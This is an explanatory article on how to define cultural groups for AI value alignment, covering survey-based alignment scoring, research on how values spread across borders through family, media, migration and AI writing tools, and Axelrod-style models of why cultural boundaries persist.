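# Defining cultural groups for AI value alignment when culture crosses borders

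## What it means to align an AI system with a culture

Value alignment means making an AI system behave in line with human values. Most of the systems discussed here are large language models, which learn from large amounts of text to generate new text. An alignment target is the set of values or preferences that a developer wants the system's behaviour to match. In *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wu and Bodhwani (2026) divide the target into what the system should do when people disagree and whose preferences define success. In cultural alignment, the preferences that define success are those of a cultural group. The term covers both making a system agree with the group's values and norms and measuring how far it already does.

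Every trained model has some target, even if nobody wrote it down. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common method, annotators compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and the developer trains the language model to give answers that the second model scores highly. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) notes that this aligns the language model with the annotators' preferences.

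### Why a single worldwide average is contested

A developer could hire annotators in every country and train on the average of their judgments. A system often has to settle on one answer, and Wu and Bodhwani grant that aggregation is useful then.

One objection to averaging is that autonomy, duty and family obligation have very different meanings across societies, according to *Positive Alignment* (2026), so a global system that assumes a single moral doctrine spreads one culture's understanding of them. Another is that training can combine people's judgments by a rule that nobody chose as fair. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) cites a 2023 result by Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell showing that when the training data leave out the circumstances that make people judge differently, preference training implicitly uses a Borda rule, which gives an option one point from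 each voter for every option that voter ranks below it. Suppose 60% of annotators rank three replies A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. Reply A averages 1.2 points per voter and reply B 1.4, so B wins although a majority preferred A. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) adds that developers could design feedback methods that preserve disagreement, but that the demand for a consistent, scalable product pushes them towards smoothing it over.

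Others reject the average but don't want to replace it with cultural targets. *Position* (2026), an essay on aligning AI to human aspirations, starts from the claim that some values produce failing societies and that an AI should not copy them merely because people hold them. It proposes a fixed minimum of competence, factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness, with room for variation in language, conventions and the many value trade-offs that respect this minimum. The essay notes the objection that such a minimum is culturally laden. Even if one accepts it, one must still decide whose values should guide the system on everything above it, which seems to include most of what people argue about within families.

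### One person and several targets

A hypothetical nurse was born in Izmir, on Turkey's Aegean coast, and lives in Cologne. She speaks Turkish, German and English, is a practising Muslim, and moderates an English-language gaming forum. She asks an AI system whether she should move her ageing mother into a care home. If the system is to respect her culture, someone must have decided which culture that is, and each of these facts about her places her in a different group.

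| What is known about her | Whose values would set the target |
|---|---|
| Lives in Cologne | Adults living in Germany |
| Born in Izmir | Adults living in Turkey, or people from Turkey wherever they now live |
| Writes in Turkish, German or English | Speakers of whichever language she happens to use |
| Practising Muslim | Practising Muslims in any country |
| Nurse | Nurses, in Germany or elsewhere |
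| Forum moderator | The forum's members, who may live anywhere |

These sets overlap and may agree on many questions. Where they disagree, the facts about her don't settle which set should count, but a definition of culture might.

### What counts as a culture

*Carefully Considering Culture* (2026) reports that anthropologists often define culture as a system of meanings, values and practices that a group shares. In practice, people who share one of these do not always share the others, so where a developer draws a group's boundary depends on which one they use.

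The first definition treats a culture as a group of people with similar moral, social and political attitudes. This definition suits questionnaires. It would group the nurse with people who give answers like hers. Those could be her German colleagues on women's careers and people at her mosque on religion, so the group's boundary may change with the topic. *Hire Your Anthropologist!* (AlKhamissi, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) reports a long-standing complaint among anthropologists that this view makes groups look more coherent and closed than they are, and hides the arguments inside them.

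If culture is shared practice, people belong to a cultural group through what they learn to do together. The nurse fasts in Ramadan, follows the routines of a German hospital ward and enforces her forum's rules about spoilers. She belongs to a different group through each practice, and the members of these groups don't have to agree about care homes. AlKhamissi and colleagues trace a related idea to the sociologist Erving Goffman, who treated cultural meaning as something people perform and negotiate in everyday encounters. On this view, one person can move between several cultures in a day.

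The third definition goes back to the anthropologist Clifford Geertz, who described culture as "webs of significance" that people themselves have spun. Orlowski, Norhashim and Koh (2025), in *Too Much Alignment; Not Enough Culture*, retell his best-known example. A twitch and a wink are the same movement of the eyelid, but a wink is a message that only someone who knows the code can understand. Under this definition, the nurse shares a culture with everyone who understands the same hints, insults and jokes. A devout and a secular resident of Izmir may disagree about nearly everything on a values questionnaire and still understand each other's insults, so they would share a culture under this definition but not under one based on values.

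People outside universities don't agree on what defines a culture either. *Cultural Perspectives and Expectations for Generative AI* (van Liemt, Shelby and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 5,629 people in 13 countries and asked them to pick, from a list of 19 social identities, the three most important when thinking about culture. "Religion or tradition" was the most common choice (48%), followed by family (39%), nationality (36%) and ethnicity or tribe (34%). In Germany, 50% chose religion or tradition, 44% family and 41% nationality. This is decent evidence that nationality is only one of several possible ways to define a cultural group, but the list combined religion and tradition in one option and omitted language, even though respondents mentioned language when they described culture in their own words.

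### The four choices behind a cultural target

Whatever definition they favour, developers building a target must decide who belongs to the group, where to get data about its members, how to combine the members' answers, and which users get the resulting target.

The membership rule decides who belongs to a cultural group. Most studies use a single attribute, usually country. Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026) used a more careful rule in *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, for which they recruited more than 700 people from China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. They checked nationality, ethnicity, country of residence, length of residence, primary language, family background and self-reported cultural identity, and admitted a person only if these indicators together consistently showed a lasting affiliation. This is sensible for research that needs clear cases. But if someone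 applied the same rule to Turkey and Germany, the nurse would quite possibly fail it for both, and the data on both cultures would then lack people like her.

The next choice is the source of data about members. Surveys are the cheapest option, but answers to general questions may not show how people decide particular cases. Yao and colleagues had participants fill in a standard values questionnaire and then rank the values that mattered in concrete situations. The questionnaire put pairs of values in the same order as the situational rankings about 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. (A language model translated the situational answers into the questionnaire's categories, so translation errors could explain some of the mismatch.) Ratings of chatbot answers are another source, but they may reflect helpfulness more than values. The same researchers found that, in conversations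 about values and controversial topics, 55.7% of users' written explanations for preferring an answer cited helpfulness, while 11.4% cited agreement with their values.

Instead of asking people, some developers ask a language model to play members of the culture. In the tests by Yao and colleagues, these simulated members varied less than real ones, and in nearly all the cultures they resembled adults under 45 more closely than older people. What developers ask members also matters. The nurse might say that people in Turkey expect a daughter to care for her mother at home, and that she herself disagrees. Yao and colleagues collected both kinds of answer from each participant and found them similar but distinct. The choice between them determines whether a target describes the culture's reputation among its members or what those members want.

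Then the developer has to combine the answers, most simply by taking the mean. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) does this with a survey question about women's careers after marriage. India's average is 2.08 on a scale from 1 to 5, so a model that scores 3.9 counts as 1.82 points too individualist. But a mean of 2.08 can come from a country where almost everyone answers 2 or from one where 73% answer 1 and 27% answer 5.

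Matching the whole distribution of a group's answers avoids this. Wu and Bodhwani write the condition as P_M(y | x, g) ≈ P_H(y | x, g), meaning that for a question x and a group g, the model should give each answer y about as often as the humans in the group do. They call this distributional pluralism and distinguish it from presenting the range of views that people in the group support (Overton pluralism) and from answering faithfully from one stated perspective (steerable pluralism). A model can match a group's overall distribution and still misrepresent the subgroups within it. In their worked example, two halves of a population choose option A with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, while the model gives them probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8. The average is 0.5 in both cases, so the model matches the population overall but is off by 0.6 for each half. If the population were Germany and the halves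 were two religious communities, a national score would not detect the error.

The last decision is the assignment rule, which determines which target applies to a given user. Researchers usually settle this by telling the model which country to imitate. A deployed system has less information about its users than recruiters have about the participants in a study. It may have the language of the message, perhaps the country of the account, and whatever the user mentions. A rule based on language would give the nurse one target when she writes to the system in Turkish about her mother and another when she drafts a forum announcement in English an hour later, which may be what she wants. Orlowski and colleagues hold that cultural alignment exists only in particular interactions and depends on the cues and intentions in the user's prompt, so they would look for the answer there. Under their proposal,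 the developer doesn't have to sort users in advance, but the system has to infer a culture from a few sentences.

### Country and language as proxies

Developers cannot observe cultural membership directly, so they use a proxy, an attribute that is easier to observe. Country and language became the usual proxies largely because of how the data are collected. Survey organisations draw their samples country by country. Language models are trained on text from the web, where software can detect a page's language far more easily than its author's religion or upbringing. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026) combines the two proxies, comparing four models with 13 slices of survey data, among them Arabic in Egypt, French in Canada and English in Kenya. A proxy chosen for convenience can still be valid, and how much of the variation in values lies between countries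 is an empirical question. However, AlKhamissi and colleagues examined 20 cultural tests for language models and list equating nation states with cultures as one of six recurring faults.

Much of this work relies on the World Values Survey, which began in 1981 and has covered almost 120 societies. It gives a representative sample in each country a standard questionnaire on religion, family, work, gender equality, democracy and similar subjects. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) counts 93,728 respondents in 64 countries in the seventh wave, which ran from 2017 to 2022. An eighth wave started in January 2024, with fieldwork planned into 2026, so most published comparisons still use the seventh. The survey samples adults who have lived in a private household in the country for six months, regardless of nationality, citizenship or language. Under these rules, the nurse is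 part of the German population, and her answers would count toward Germany's results. National teams must translate the questionnaire into any language spoken by at least 15% of the population. Turkish falls below that threshold in Germany, so she would most likely answer in German.

To score a model, researchers give it the same survey questions that people answered and measure how close its answers are to theirs. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (Wightman, Bied and De Bie, 2026) does this with the European Social Survey, using a simple formula. For one person and one question, the score is 1 − |p − m| / R, where p is the person's answer, m is the model's and R is the number of possible answers. If the person answers 2 on a five-point scale and the model answers 4, the score is 0.6. A group's score is the average over questions and then over people. The lowest possible score on a five-point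 question is 0.2, so an average of 0.6 on such questions indicates less agreement than it would on a scale starting at 0.

Other studies compare whole distributions of answers. Bravansky, Trhlik and Barez (2025), in *Rethinking AI Cultural Alignment*, asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to answer 72 two-option survey questions as someone from a given country would. On a scale where higher means closer, it scored 0.66 for the United States and Japan, 0.60 for China and 0.58 for India. When the model could reason before answering, China's score rose to 0.68. That gain equals the original gap between the United States and India, and the uncertainty ranges overlap, so small differences between countries in such scores deserve little weight.

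Wightman and colleagues suspect that models saw the World Values Survey's questions and published results in training. If so, a good score could partly reflect memorization. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (2026) also points out that most scores treat each question separately, even though people's answers to different questions are correlated. A model could match German answers on religion and on family separately and still combine them in a way that hardly anyone in Germany does.

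## How values and practices spread across borders

Country and language can stand in for culture only to the extent that people learn their values from others who share their country or language. To study that learning, researchers divide a culture into cultural traits, which are single beliefs, values, norms or practices that one person can learn from another. Cultural diffusion is the spread of these traits between populations. Traits cross borders through migrants, television programmes, treaties and, more recently, software that helps people write.

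The spread of a practice is easier to show than the spread of a value. The nurse's colleagues in Cologne may eat kebab every week without changing their view of what a daughter owes her mother. Alignment targets mostly concern values, but much of the evidence on diffusion is about practices.

### Parents, peers and institutions

The usual way to classify the routes of cultural transmission comes from Luigi Luca Cavalli-Sforza and Marcus Feldman, who adapted models from genetics in 1981. Children learn from parents (vertical transmission), people of similar age learn from each other (horizontal), and younger people learn from older people outside the family, such as teachers (oblique). Schools, congregations and other institutions pass on culture mainly by the oblique route. Cavalli-Sforza and Feldman expected the effect of this route to depend on the number of teachers. Traditions should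 last when a like-minded community influences each young member, but a population can change quickly when one teacher or celebrity influences many people, because the next influential figure may teach something else.

*Cultural transmission of attitudes and behaviours from parents, peers and grandparents* (Tamariz, Walker and colleagues, 2026) compared the influence of parents and friends. The researchers surveyed 1,905 students at the University of Western Australia in Perth, who recruited 4,000 of their parents, grandparents and friends to answer the same 27 questions. The researchers condensed the answers into eight scores. For the 582 students with at least one parent and one friend in the data, they estimated how closely the student's score followed the parents' score with the friends' score held constant, and vice versa. A value of 0.52 in the table means students scored 0.52 standard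 deviations higher, on average, when their parents scored one standard deviation higher.

| Score | Link with parents | Link with friends | Share of differences among students that both explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religiosity | 0.52 | 0.27 | 44% |
| Right-wing politics | 0.31 | 0.30 | 21% |
| Environmentalism | 0.23 | 0.28 | 17% |
| Healthy living | 0.22 | 0.26 | 14% |
| Social life | 0.16 | 0.25 | 10% |
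| Screen use | 0.15 | 0.22 | 8% |
| Music | 0.06 | 0.09 | 1% |
| Reading | 0.06 | 0.06 | 1% |

Students resembled their parents most clearly in religiosity. In screen use and social life they resembled their friends more than their parents, though neither link was strong, and their enthusiasm for music or reading was hardly related to that of either group. Grandparents' religiosity also predicted the students', but mostly because it predicted the parents'.

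A second analysis shows the size of these influences more clearly. The researchers split each score at its average, classing each person as religious or not, right-wing or left-wing, and so on. They then assumed that a student's chance of having a trait is a baseline, plus a fixed amount if the parents have it and another if the friends do. For religiosity, the baseline is 0.10, parents add 0.42 and friends add 0.18. A student with religious parents and non-religious friends thus has a 52% chance of being religious, compared with 28% for a student with religious friends and non-religious parents. For right-wing politics, the baseline is 0.14, parents add 0.19 and friends add 0.21. Under this model, even a student whose parents and friends are all right-wing has a 46% chance of being left-wing. Teachers, media, friends outside the survey or the student's own thinking could explain this, but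 their effects can't be separated with these data.

None of this evidence proves that people learned from each other. People choose friends who already resemble them, and families share genes. Twin studies attribute a substantial part of adult differences in religiosity and political attitudes to genes. Children can also influence their parents, as when teenagers change their parents' attitudes towards immigrants. In Perth, students' friends resembled the students' grandparents in religion, though they had probably not met most of them, which suggests that families and friends often come from the same religious circles. The Perth study also covered students at only one university, where 72% of the participating students were women and many recruited nobody.

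Still, the resemblance between students and their parents looks durable. In 1982 Cavalli-Sforza, Feldman and colleagues found a correlation of 0.57 between American students' religion and their parents'. Four decades later, Tamariz and colleagues found 0.59 for religiosity in Australia. Friends resembled each other considerably more than before. Their correlation for religiosity was 0.41, whereas no topic exceeded 0.20 in 1982. The researchers don't know why. Friends might communicate more often now, or international students might have recruited fellow nationals, who tend to share their religion, as the friends in the study. If the second explanation is right, a student can move to Perth and still have her religion reinforced by people from home.

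### Media

Broadcasting is an extreme case of one source influencing many people, and it can reach villages that few strangers visit. In *The Power of TV*, Jensen and Oster (2009) studied what happened when cable television came to rural India, using a survey that followed households in 180 villages from 2001 to 2003. During that time, 21 of the villages got cable.

Jensen and Oster compare each woman's answers across years. A simplified form of their equation is y = βc + γ + δ + τX + ε, where y is a woman's answer in a given year and c is 1 if her village has cable that year and 0 otherwise. The change that accompanies cable is β. The other terms account for everything stable about her (γ), changes common to all villages that year (δ), the effect τ of characteristics X such as income and age, and the remaining variation (ε). They found that after cable arrived, women considered wife-beating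 less acceptable, had a weaker preference for sons, gained autonomy and had fewer children.

Iversen and Palmer-Jones (2018), in *All You Need is Cable TV?*, reran the analysis with the original data and code. They reproduced most of the results but found that the changes were uneven. The survey asked whether it was acceptable for a husband to beat his wife in each of six situations. Cable reduced the average number of situations in which women accepted beating by 0.16. Acceptance fell by about 7 percentage points for bad cooking and 4 for neglecting the children, but did not measurably change for suspected infidelity, disrespect or leaving home without telling the husband. Cable also did not change the share of women who rejected beating in all six situations. Women became 8 percentage points more likely to have a say in major household purchases, but no more likely to have a say in their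 own healthcare.

Jensen and Oster described one of the items that moved most as a question about a wife whose family fails to give expected money or jewellery, but the question actually asked about a wife who misuses household money. The interviewers had changed the wording because an alleged dowry murder was in the news. About 80% of women in Tamil Nadu accepted beating a wife for misusing household money, compared with 3.1% in a national survey that used the original wording. Without this item, the average fall shrinks from 0.16 to 0.11 and is only marginally significant.

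The effect also depended on schooling. The number of accepted situations fell by 0.32 for women with some education, but by only about 0.06 for women with none, who made up 53.8% of the sample. Watching television was apparently not enough to change these women's views much, since many of them did watch. In villages with cable, 83% of uneducated women in households with a set watched at least once a week, as did 38% of those in households without one.

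Iversen and Palmer-Jones also simulated surveys with a similar design and found that, with so few villages changing status, such a survey would usually miss effects of the size reported. This makes any statistically significant results more likely to be false positives. They were also concerned by how quickly attitudes changed. The shift came in the same year that cable arrived, so something else may have happened in those villages at the same time. Altogether, this is fair evidence that some attitudes changed among women with schooling, but poor evidence of a general change in values. Because the survey did not record which programmes people watched, it cannot show whether the ideas came from abroad or from Indian cities.

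Researchers know much more about the programmes in Brazil. La Ferrara, Chong and Duryea (2008), in *Soap Operas and Fertility*, examined Rede Globo, a network with an effective monopoly on producing the country's soap operas, or novelas. In 115 novelas that Globo aired between 1965 and 1999, 72% of the main female characters aged 50 or below had no children, and 21% had one. Real families were much larger, although Brazil's fertility rate fell from 5.8 children per woman in 1970 to 2.9 in 1991.

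Globo's signal reached different areas in different years, so the researchers could compare how births changed in places with and without it. Between 1980 and 1991, the signal lowered a woman's chance of giving birth in a given year by 6% of the average. Having two more years of schooling was associated with a similar difference. The reduction was 8% at ages 25 to 34 and 11% at ages 35 to 44, with no significant change among younger women. Women seem to have stopped having children earlier rather than started later.

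Governments often gave broadcasting licences to political allies, which makes it less likely that Globo simply expanded into places where families were already shrinking. Births also fell only after the signal arrived, and a signal in neighbouring areas had no effect. The journal version, La Ferrara, Chong and Duryea (2012), has the same main findings.

Poorer and less educated women responded more strongly, the reverse of the Indian pattern. La Ferrara and colleagues reason that such women had less access to written information and knew fewer people with small families. The same was presumably true in rural India, so this cannot be the whole explanation. The programmes themselves may matter more, since Globo set its novelas in recognisable places, used everyday language and had its characters celebrate holidays on the same dates as the audience.

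Several findings suggest that the stories themselves influenced viewers. Parents in areas with the signal were more likely to name children after the main characters in that year's novelas. Births fell more among women close in age to the heroines, and in years just after novelas about upward social mobility. By contrast, the arrival of a second network, SBT, had no significant effect on fertility. SBT showed programmes from Mexico and the United States, which Brazilians generally did not regard as realistic portraits of their society. This may be the study's most informative result about diffusion across borders, because SBT's programmes were the imported ones, although the two networks also differed in other ways. The idea of the small family reached Brazilian villages through the work of Brazilian writers, some of whom had joined Globo as opponents of the military government and wanted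 to spread new ideas.

Having fewer children is a practice, and the census doesn't record attitudes, so it can't show whether women's values changed or only their behavior. The novelas may have led some women to want smaller families, while others may have already wanted them and found it easier to act on that wish once the heroines had small families.

### Online communities

Unlike television audiences, members of an online community can reply to what they see and learn from one another. Members of the nurse's gaming forum teach its rules about spoilers to people in any country, which is one reason to consider such communities as alignment targets in their own right. However, tracing how a norm passes from one user to the next is difficult, much more so than counting the tastes that users in different countries share.

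Vieira, Lohmann and colleagues (2022), in *The interplay of migration and cultural similarity between countries*, did this with the audience estimates that Facebook gives to advertisers. Users declare some of their interests, and Facebook infers others from what they post, like and share. In the United States, for example, it classed 5.4 million of 230 million users as interested in kebab. Of the 9,309 interests that Facebook filed under food and drink, 996 had more than 1,000 followers in every one of the 16 countries in the study. The researchers then removed restaurants, brands and kitchen utensils, which left 728.

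The researchers then gave each country a list of 50 foods and drinks, chosen by the share of each item's worldwide Facebook audience that lived there. Together the lists contained 394 different items, compared with the 800 they would have contained if none had overlapped. To compare two countries, the researchers measured how similar their levels of interest were across the items on one country's list, then repeated this with the other country's list, which could give a different result. Users in the United States showed more interest in other countries' food than users elsewhere showed in American food. Users in Indonesia, Japan, Russia and Turkey had little interest in most foreign food.

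Vieira and colleagues also used the World Values Survey to test whether countries with similar tastes in food have similar values. For each country, they listed the five most similar countries by food and the five most similar by values, then divided the number of countries on both lists by the number on at least one. The result was about 0.22 for lists of five and 0.5 for lists of ten, which they regard as relatively close agreement. But each country has only 15 others to be compared with, so random lists would score about 0.21 and 0.51. These figures therefore provide no evidence that countries with similar tastes in food have similar values.

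The data also don't show that anyone acquired a taste on Facebook. A user in Chicago who likes kebab may have discovered it through a post or at a local shop. Vieira and colleagues think the people who open such shops are a large part of the explanation.

### Migration

Migrants can influence the people they join, be changed by them, and influence the people they left behind. To examine influence on the destination, Vieira and colleagues ranked the other 15 countries in two ways for each country in their study. One ranking showed how many immigrants came from each country, and the other showed how much local users liked that country's food and drink. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that the two orders were identical, and 0 that they were unrelated. The correlation was 0.82 in Spain, 0.75 in Malaysia and 0.65 in both Australia and France, and it was statistically significant in nine of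 the 16 countries. It was 0.31 in Turkey, 0.02 in the United States and −0.17 in Indonesia. (The American figure leaves out immigrants from China, which the study could not include because people there do not use Facebook.)

Even Spain's tastes match migration less closely than the correlation suggests. Among the countries studied, Britain had sent Spain the most immigrants, but British food ranked only seventh in Spanish users' tastes. Chilean food ranked first, although Chile was only the sixth-largest source of immigrants. A shared language and history probably explain some of this. Similarity may also cause migration, because people prefer to move where they expect to fit in, and data from a single year can't show whether the similarity or the migration came first. Argentines living in Spain also count as Spanish users, so their fondness for Argentine food raises Spain's score even if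 their neighbours never try it.

How much the destination changes migrants probably depends on which people from home they stay in contact with. When the nurse left Izmir, she lost daily contact with her teachers and neighbours but not with her mother. If the results from Perth apply to her, her religion should change more slowly than her social habits, but this is a guess because the Australian researchers did not follow people who moved.

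Migrants also influence the places they come from. *Social Remittances* (1998), by the sociologist Peggy Levitt, is named for the ideas, behaviours, identities and social connections that migrants send home in addition to money. Levitt studied a village in the Dominican Republic and the many villagers who had moved to Boston. Ideas travelled back through visits, phone calls, letters and videotapes. She distinguished normative structures (ideas, values and beliefs) from systems of practice (the actions that these shape). Fieldwork like hers is good for showing how an idea passes between households, but it cannot measure how much this changes whole countries.

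*Migration and Cultural Change* (2020), by Hillel Rapoport, Sulin Sardoschau and Arthur Silve, examines whether two countries' values become more alike as migration between them increases. It uses World Values Survey answers from 1981 to 2014 to calculate how similar the values of many pairs of countries were at different times. Countries did converge as migration increased, mostly because values and norms spread from the migrants' destination back to their country of origin. The results did not support the fear that immigrants threaten the host country's culture.

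Unlike the Facebook data, this evidence is about values, but the direction of influence is less certain than the convergence. The similarity score for a pair of countries doesn't show which of them changed, so Rapoport and his co-authors inferred the direction using a theoretical model that predicts different patterns for different mechanisms. Countries that exchange more migrants may also start to trade more or watch each other's films, which could also make their values more similar.

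If both studies are roughly right, migration can spread food and values in opposite directions. People in the destination country learn to like the immigrants' cooking, while the immigrants' relatives at home pick up some of the destination's values. A developer who inferred the values of Cologne's residents from the number of kebab shops there could therefore be badly wrong. Survey answers from Izmir may already reflect what people there have heard from relatives in Germany.

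### International organisations

International organisations can spread a norm through governments, without large numbers of people migrating or watching the same programme. The best-known account of this is *World Society and the Nation-State* (1997) by John Meyer, John Boli, George Thomas and Francisco Ramirez. It argues that countries with very different histories and levels of wealth have similar constitutions, ministries and school systems because governments copy worldwide models of what a proper state does. Intergovernmental bodies, scientists, professional associations and campaigning organisations develop and promote these models. Governments adopt them partly to be recognised as legitimate, even where the models suit local needs badly.

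Meyer and his co-authors imagine an island society that the rest of the world has only just discovered. They predict that it would soon have a government with the usual ministries, schools and official statistics. They also expect a gap between policy and practice, which they call decoupling. A government may sign a convention on women's rights and do little to carry it out. The spread of laws against domestic violence is therefore weak evidence of what people in the adopting countries think about such violence.

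*Increasing Rejection of Intimate Partner Violence* (Pierotti, 2013) used the Demographic and Health Surveys to track women's attitudes in 26 countries. In 23 of them, women became more likely to reject partner violence during the 2000s. Urbanisation, education, media access and younger generations replacing older ones explained less than half of the trend. Attitudes changed in the same direction among women of all ages and social positions. Pierotti concludes that global cultural diffusion played an important role, because local causes were unlikely to have produced such a fast and uniform change.

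She argues by ruling out other explanations. The surveys do not show that a woman in a particular village heard about the norm from a campaign or an official. One alternative she considers is growing access to media, but an international norm might also reach a village through radio and television. Some women may have learned which answer an interviewer wants to hear. That would be a kind of diffusion, since they would know the norm, but it would not mean that they agreed with it. Her results concern what women accept, so they also do not show whether husbands became less violent. The Brazilian researchers, by contrast, had plenty of data on what people did but none on what they thought.

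### Language models

Language models can spread traits by supplying some of the words that people write. Dhruv Agarwal, Mor Naaman and Aditya Vashistha tested this in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2025). In their experiment, 118 participants from India and the United States wrote short texts on subjects such as their favourite food or festival, with or without suggestions from a language model as they typed. The suggestions made the Indian participants' writing more like the Americans', in what they described and how they described it. The model tended to suggest pizza as a favourite food and Christmas as a favourite holiday. The suggestions also sped up the Americans' writing more than the Indians'.

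The experiment offers firmer evidence of cause and effect than the studies of television or migration do, because the researchers controlled which texts were written with suggestions. However, it was small and covered a few short pieces of writing. It showed that a way of writing spread, but it did not measure what people believed afterwards. Someone who accepts a suggested sentence about Christmas does not necessarily come to prefer Christmas to Diwali. Whether months of accepting such sentences would change a person's values is an open question.

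A popular AI model fits Cavalli-Sforza and Feldman's description of a single teacher with many pupils, the case where they expected fast change. Whether such change makes populations more alike overall also depends on what keeps them apart. Popular models also complicate cultural alignment in practice. Orlowski and colleagues favour having a system infer a user's culture from the user's own messages, but if the user drafted those messages with a writing assistant, some of the cues in them will have come from another model.

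## Why cultural boundaries survive contact

If people become more alike whenever they interact, and traits keep crossing borders, the differences between populations should eventually disappear. In *The Complexity of Cooperation* (1997), the political scientist Robert Axelrod built a computer model to find out why these differences might persist.

### Neighbours who copy each other

The model consists of 100 sites on a ten-by-ten grid, which can stand for people or villages. Each site has a culture with five features, such as language, religion or style of dress, and each feature takes one of ten possible traits. A culture is therefore a list of five digits, and every site starts with a random one. The simulation then repeats these steps:

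1. Pick a random site and one of its neighbours to the north, south, east or west.
2. Calculate the share of features on which the two have the same trait. This share is the probability that they interact.
3. If they interact, the site copies its neighbour's trait on one randomly chosen feature where they differ.

In Axelrod's example, a site with the culture 82330 has a neighbour with the culture 67730. They share the last two of their five features, so they interact with a probability of 0.4. If they interact, the site might copy its neighbour's first feature, the 6, and become 62330. The two would then share three features, and the probability would rise to 0.6. Neighbours who share no features have a probability of 0, so neither can learn directly from the other, however long they live side by side.

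Each of the five features has a one in ten chance of matching at the start, so about 59% of neighbouring pairs (0.9⁵) have nothing in common. Many of these boundaries dissolve later, because a site can copy a trait from a third site and so gain something in common with a neighbour it could not copy from before. The simulation ends when every pair of neighbours is either identical or completely different. In 100 runs, the median number of separate regions left was three. A single culture covered the whole grid in 14% of the runs, and more than six regions survived in 10%.

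The number of surviving regions depends heavily on the number of features and traits. The table shows the average over ten runs and, in brackets, the expected share of neighbours that start with nothing in common.

| | 5 possible traits | 10 possible traits | 15 possible traits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 features | 1.0 (33%) | 3.2 (59%) | 20.0 (71%) |
| 10 features | 1.0 (11%) | 1.0 (35%) | 1.4 (50%) |
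| 15 features | 1.0 (4%) | 1.0 (21%) | 1.2 (36%) |

More possible traits make a match less likely, which preserves boundaries. More features have the opposite effect because they give neighbours more chances to have something in common, and a single match is enough for the copying to begin. Contact over longer distances also reduces diversity. Averaged over the nine kinds of culture in the table, 3.4 regions survived when each site had four neighbours, 2.5 when it had eight and 1.5 when it had twelve.

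Small groups tend to disappear even though nothing in the rules favours large ones. When two neighbouring regions differ on only one feature, the border between them wanders at random and usually reaches the far edge of the smaller region first. A minority practice can therefore die out without being less useful or attractive than the practice that replaced it.

Large grids ended up with fewer cultures than medium-sized ones, which surprised Axelrod. With five features and fifteen traits, the number of regions peaked at about 23 on a 12-by-12 grid and fell to about two on a 100-by-100 grid. Large grids take longer to settle, which gives their boundaries more time to dissolve. The only relevant data he could find, from the Solomon Islands, have the opposite pattern. Islands of less than 100 square miles have one language each, and larger ones have roughly one more for every additional 190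 square miles.

The model shows that boundaries can survive even if every interaction makes two people more alike, but it explains the boundaries in a city like Cologne less convincingly. Real cultures have far more than five features, and the nurse and her German colleagues share a language, a profession and a canteen, so the model predicts that they should converge completely.

### Random change and mass media

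People also change independently of their neighbours, as when someone invents a recipe or a pronunciation shifts. Axelrod called this cultural drift and mostly left it for others to study. *Global culture* (Klemm, Eguíluz and colleagues, 2003) added it to the model as random changes to single traits and found that the surviving regions were fragile. Suppose the cultures 11111 and 22222 share a frozen boundary. If one site on the 11111 side changes to 11112, it has a trait in common with its 22222 neighbour, and copying can begin.

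A little drift therefore leads to a single culture, while a lot of it prevents stable regions from forming, according to *Another phase transition in the Axelrod model* (2016). Diversity survives only in a narrow range between the two, and *Effects of Mass Media action on the Axelrod Model with Social Influence* (2010) notes that this range shrinks as the population grows. The review *Statistical physics of social dynamics* (2007) explains that even the slightest drift causes permanent disorder in an extremely large population, because changes take longer to settle in larger populations and new ones arrive before the old ones have settled.

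In *Local Convergence and Global Diversity*, Flache and Macy (2011) make diversity last by having several neighbours influence a site together instead of one at a time. In their version of the model, the neighbours usually bring a lone innovator back into agreement with them. Flache and Macy conclude that cultural groups may sustain global diversity by discouraging experimentation among their own members. If so, the groups with the clearest boundaries may also be those where disagreement is hardest to express, and a survey of such a group could miss some of that disagreement.

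Less obviously, mass media can help separate cultures survive. *Information Feedback and Mass Media Effects in Cultural Dynamics* (González-Avella, Cosenza and colleagues, 2007) modelled a media message as an additional neighbour for every site, made up of the most common trait on each feature. The message made the population more uniform when sites interacted with it rarely, but more separate cultures survived when they interacted with it often. Sites that already had much in common with the message converged on it, while those that had nothing in common with it could not, and all of them interacted less with the neighbours that might have closed the gap.

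Peres and Fontanari (2009), in *Mass media destabilizes the cultural homogeneous regime in Axelrod's model*, found that even a tiny amount of exposure to an unchanging message breaks up a uniform culture if the grid is large enough. Cosenza, Alvarez-Llamoza and colleagues (2020), in *Leaders and obstacles raise cultural boundaries*, replaced the broadcast message with opinion leaders who share one fixed culture and influence their neighbours. When leaders occupied 0.5% of a 50-by-50 grid, everyone else adopted their culture. At 4%, the population split into many cultures, with the leaders concentrated along the boundaries between them.

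In these versions, a message cannot influence anyone who shares nothing with it. Some evidence from Brazil supports this assumption. Soap operas set in familiar places changed behaviour there and imported programmes apparently did not, but that is a single comparison between two networks. *Effects of Mass Media and Cultural Drift* instead lets the message reach everyone, and compares its predictions with data from a campaign that promoted vasectomies in Brazil. The effect of contact in these models thus depends on details the modeller chooses, and only data on real populations can show which choices are realistic.

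### Four decades of survey answers

In *Worldwide divergence of values*, Jackson and Medvedev (2024) tested whether the values of 76 countries became more alike between 1981 and 2022. They used answers from 406,185 people to the 40 values questions included in all seven waves of the World Values Survey. They rescaled the answers to run from 0 to 1, calculated each country's average on each question, and measured the spread of these averages across countries (their standard deviation). The spread tended to increase over time for 27 of the 40 questions.

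The spread grew most on questions about tolerance of individual choices. Between the first and last waves, it grew by 141% on whether homosexuality is justifiable, 94% on prostitution, 61% on euthanasia and 42% on whether children should learn obedience. Between each country's first and most recent surveys, the share of people who named obedience as an important quality in a child fell from 39% to 18% in Australia and rose from 32% to 49% in Pakistan.

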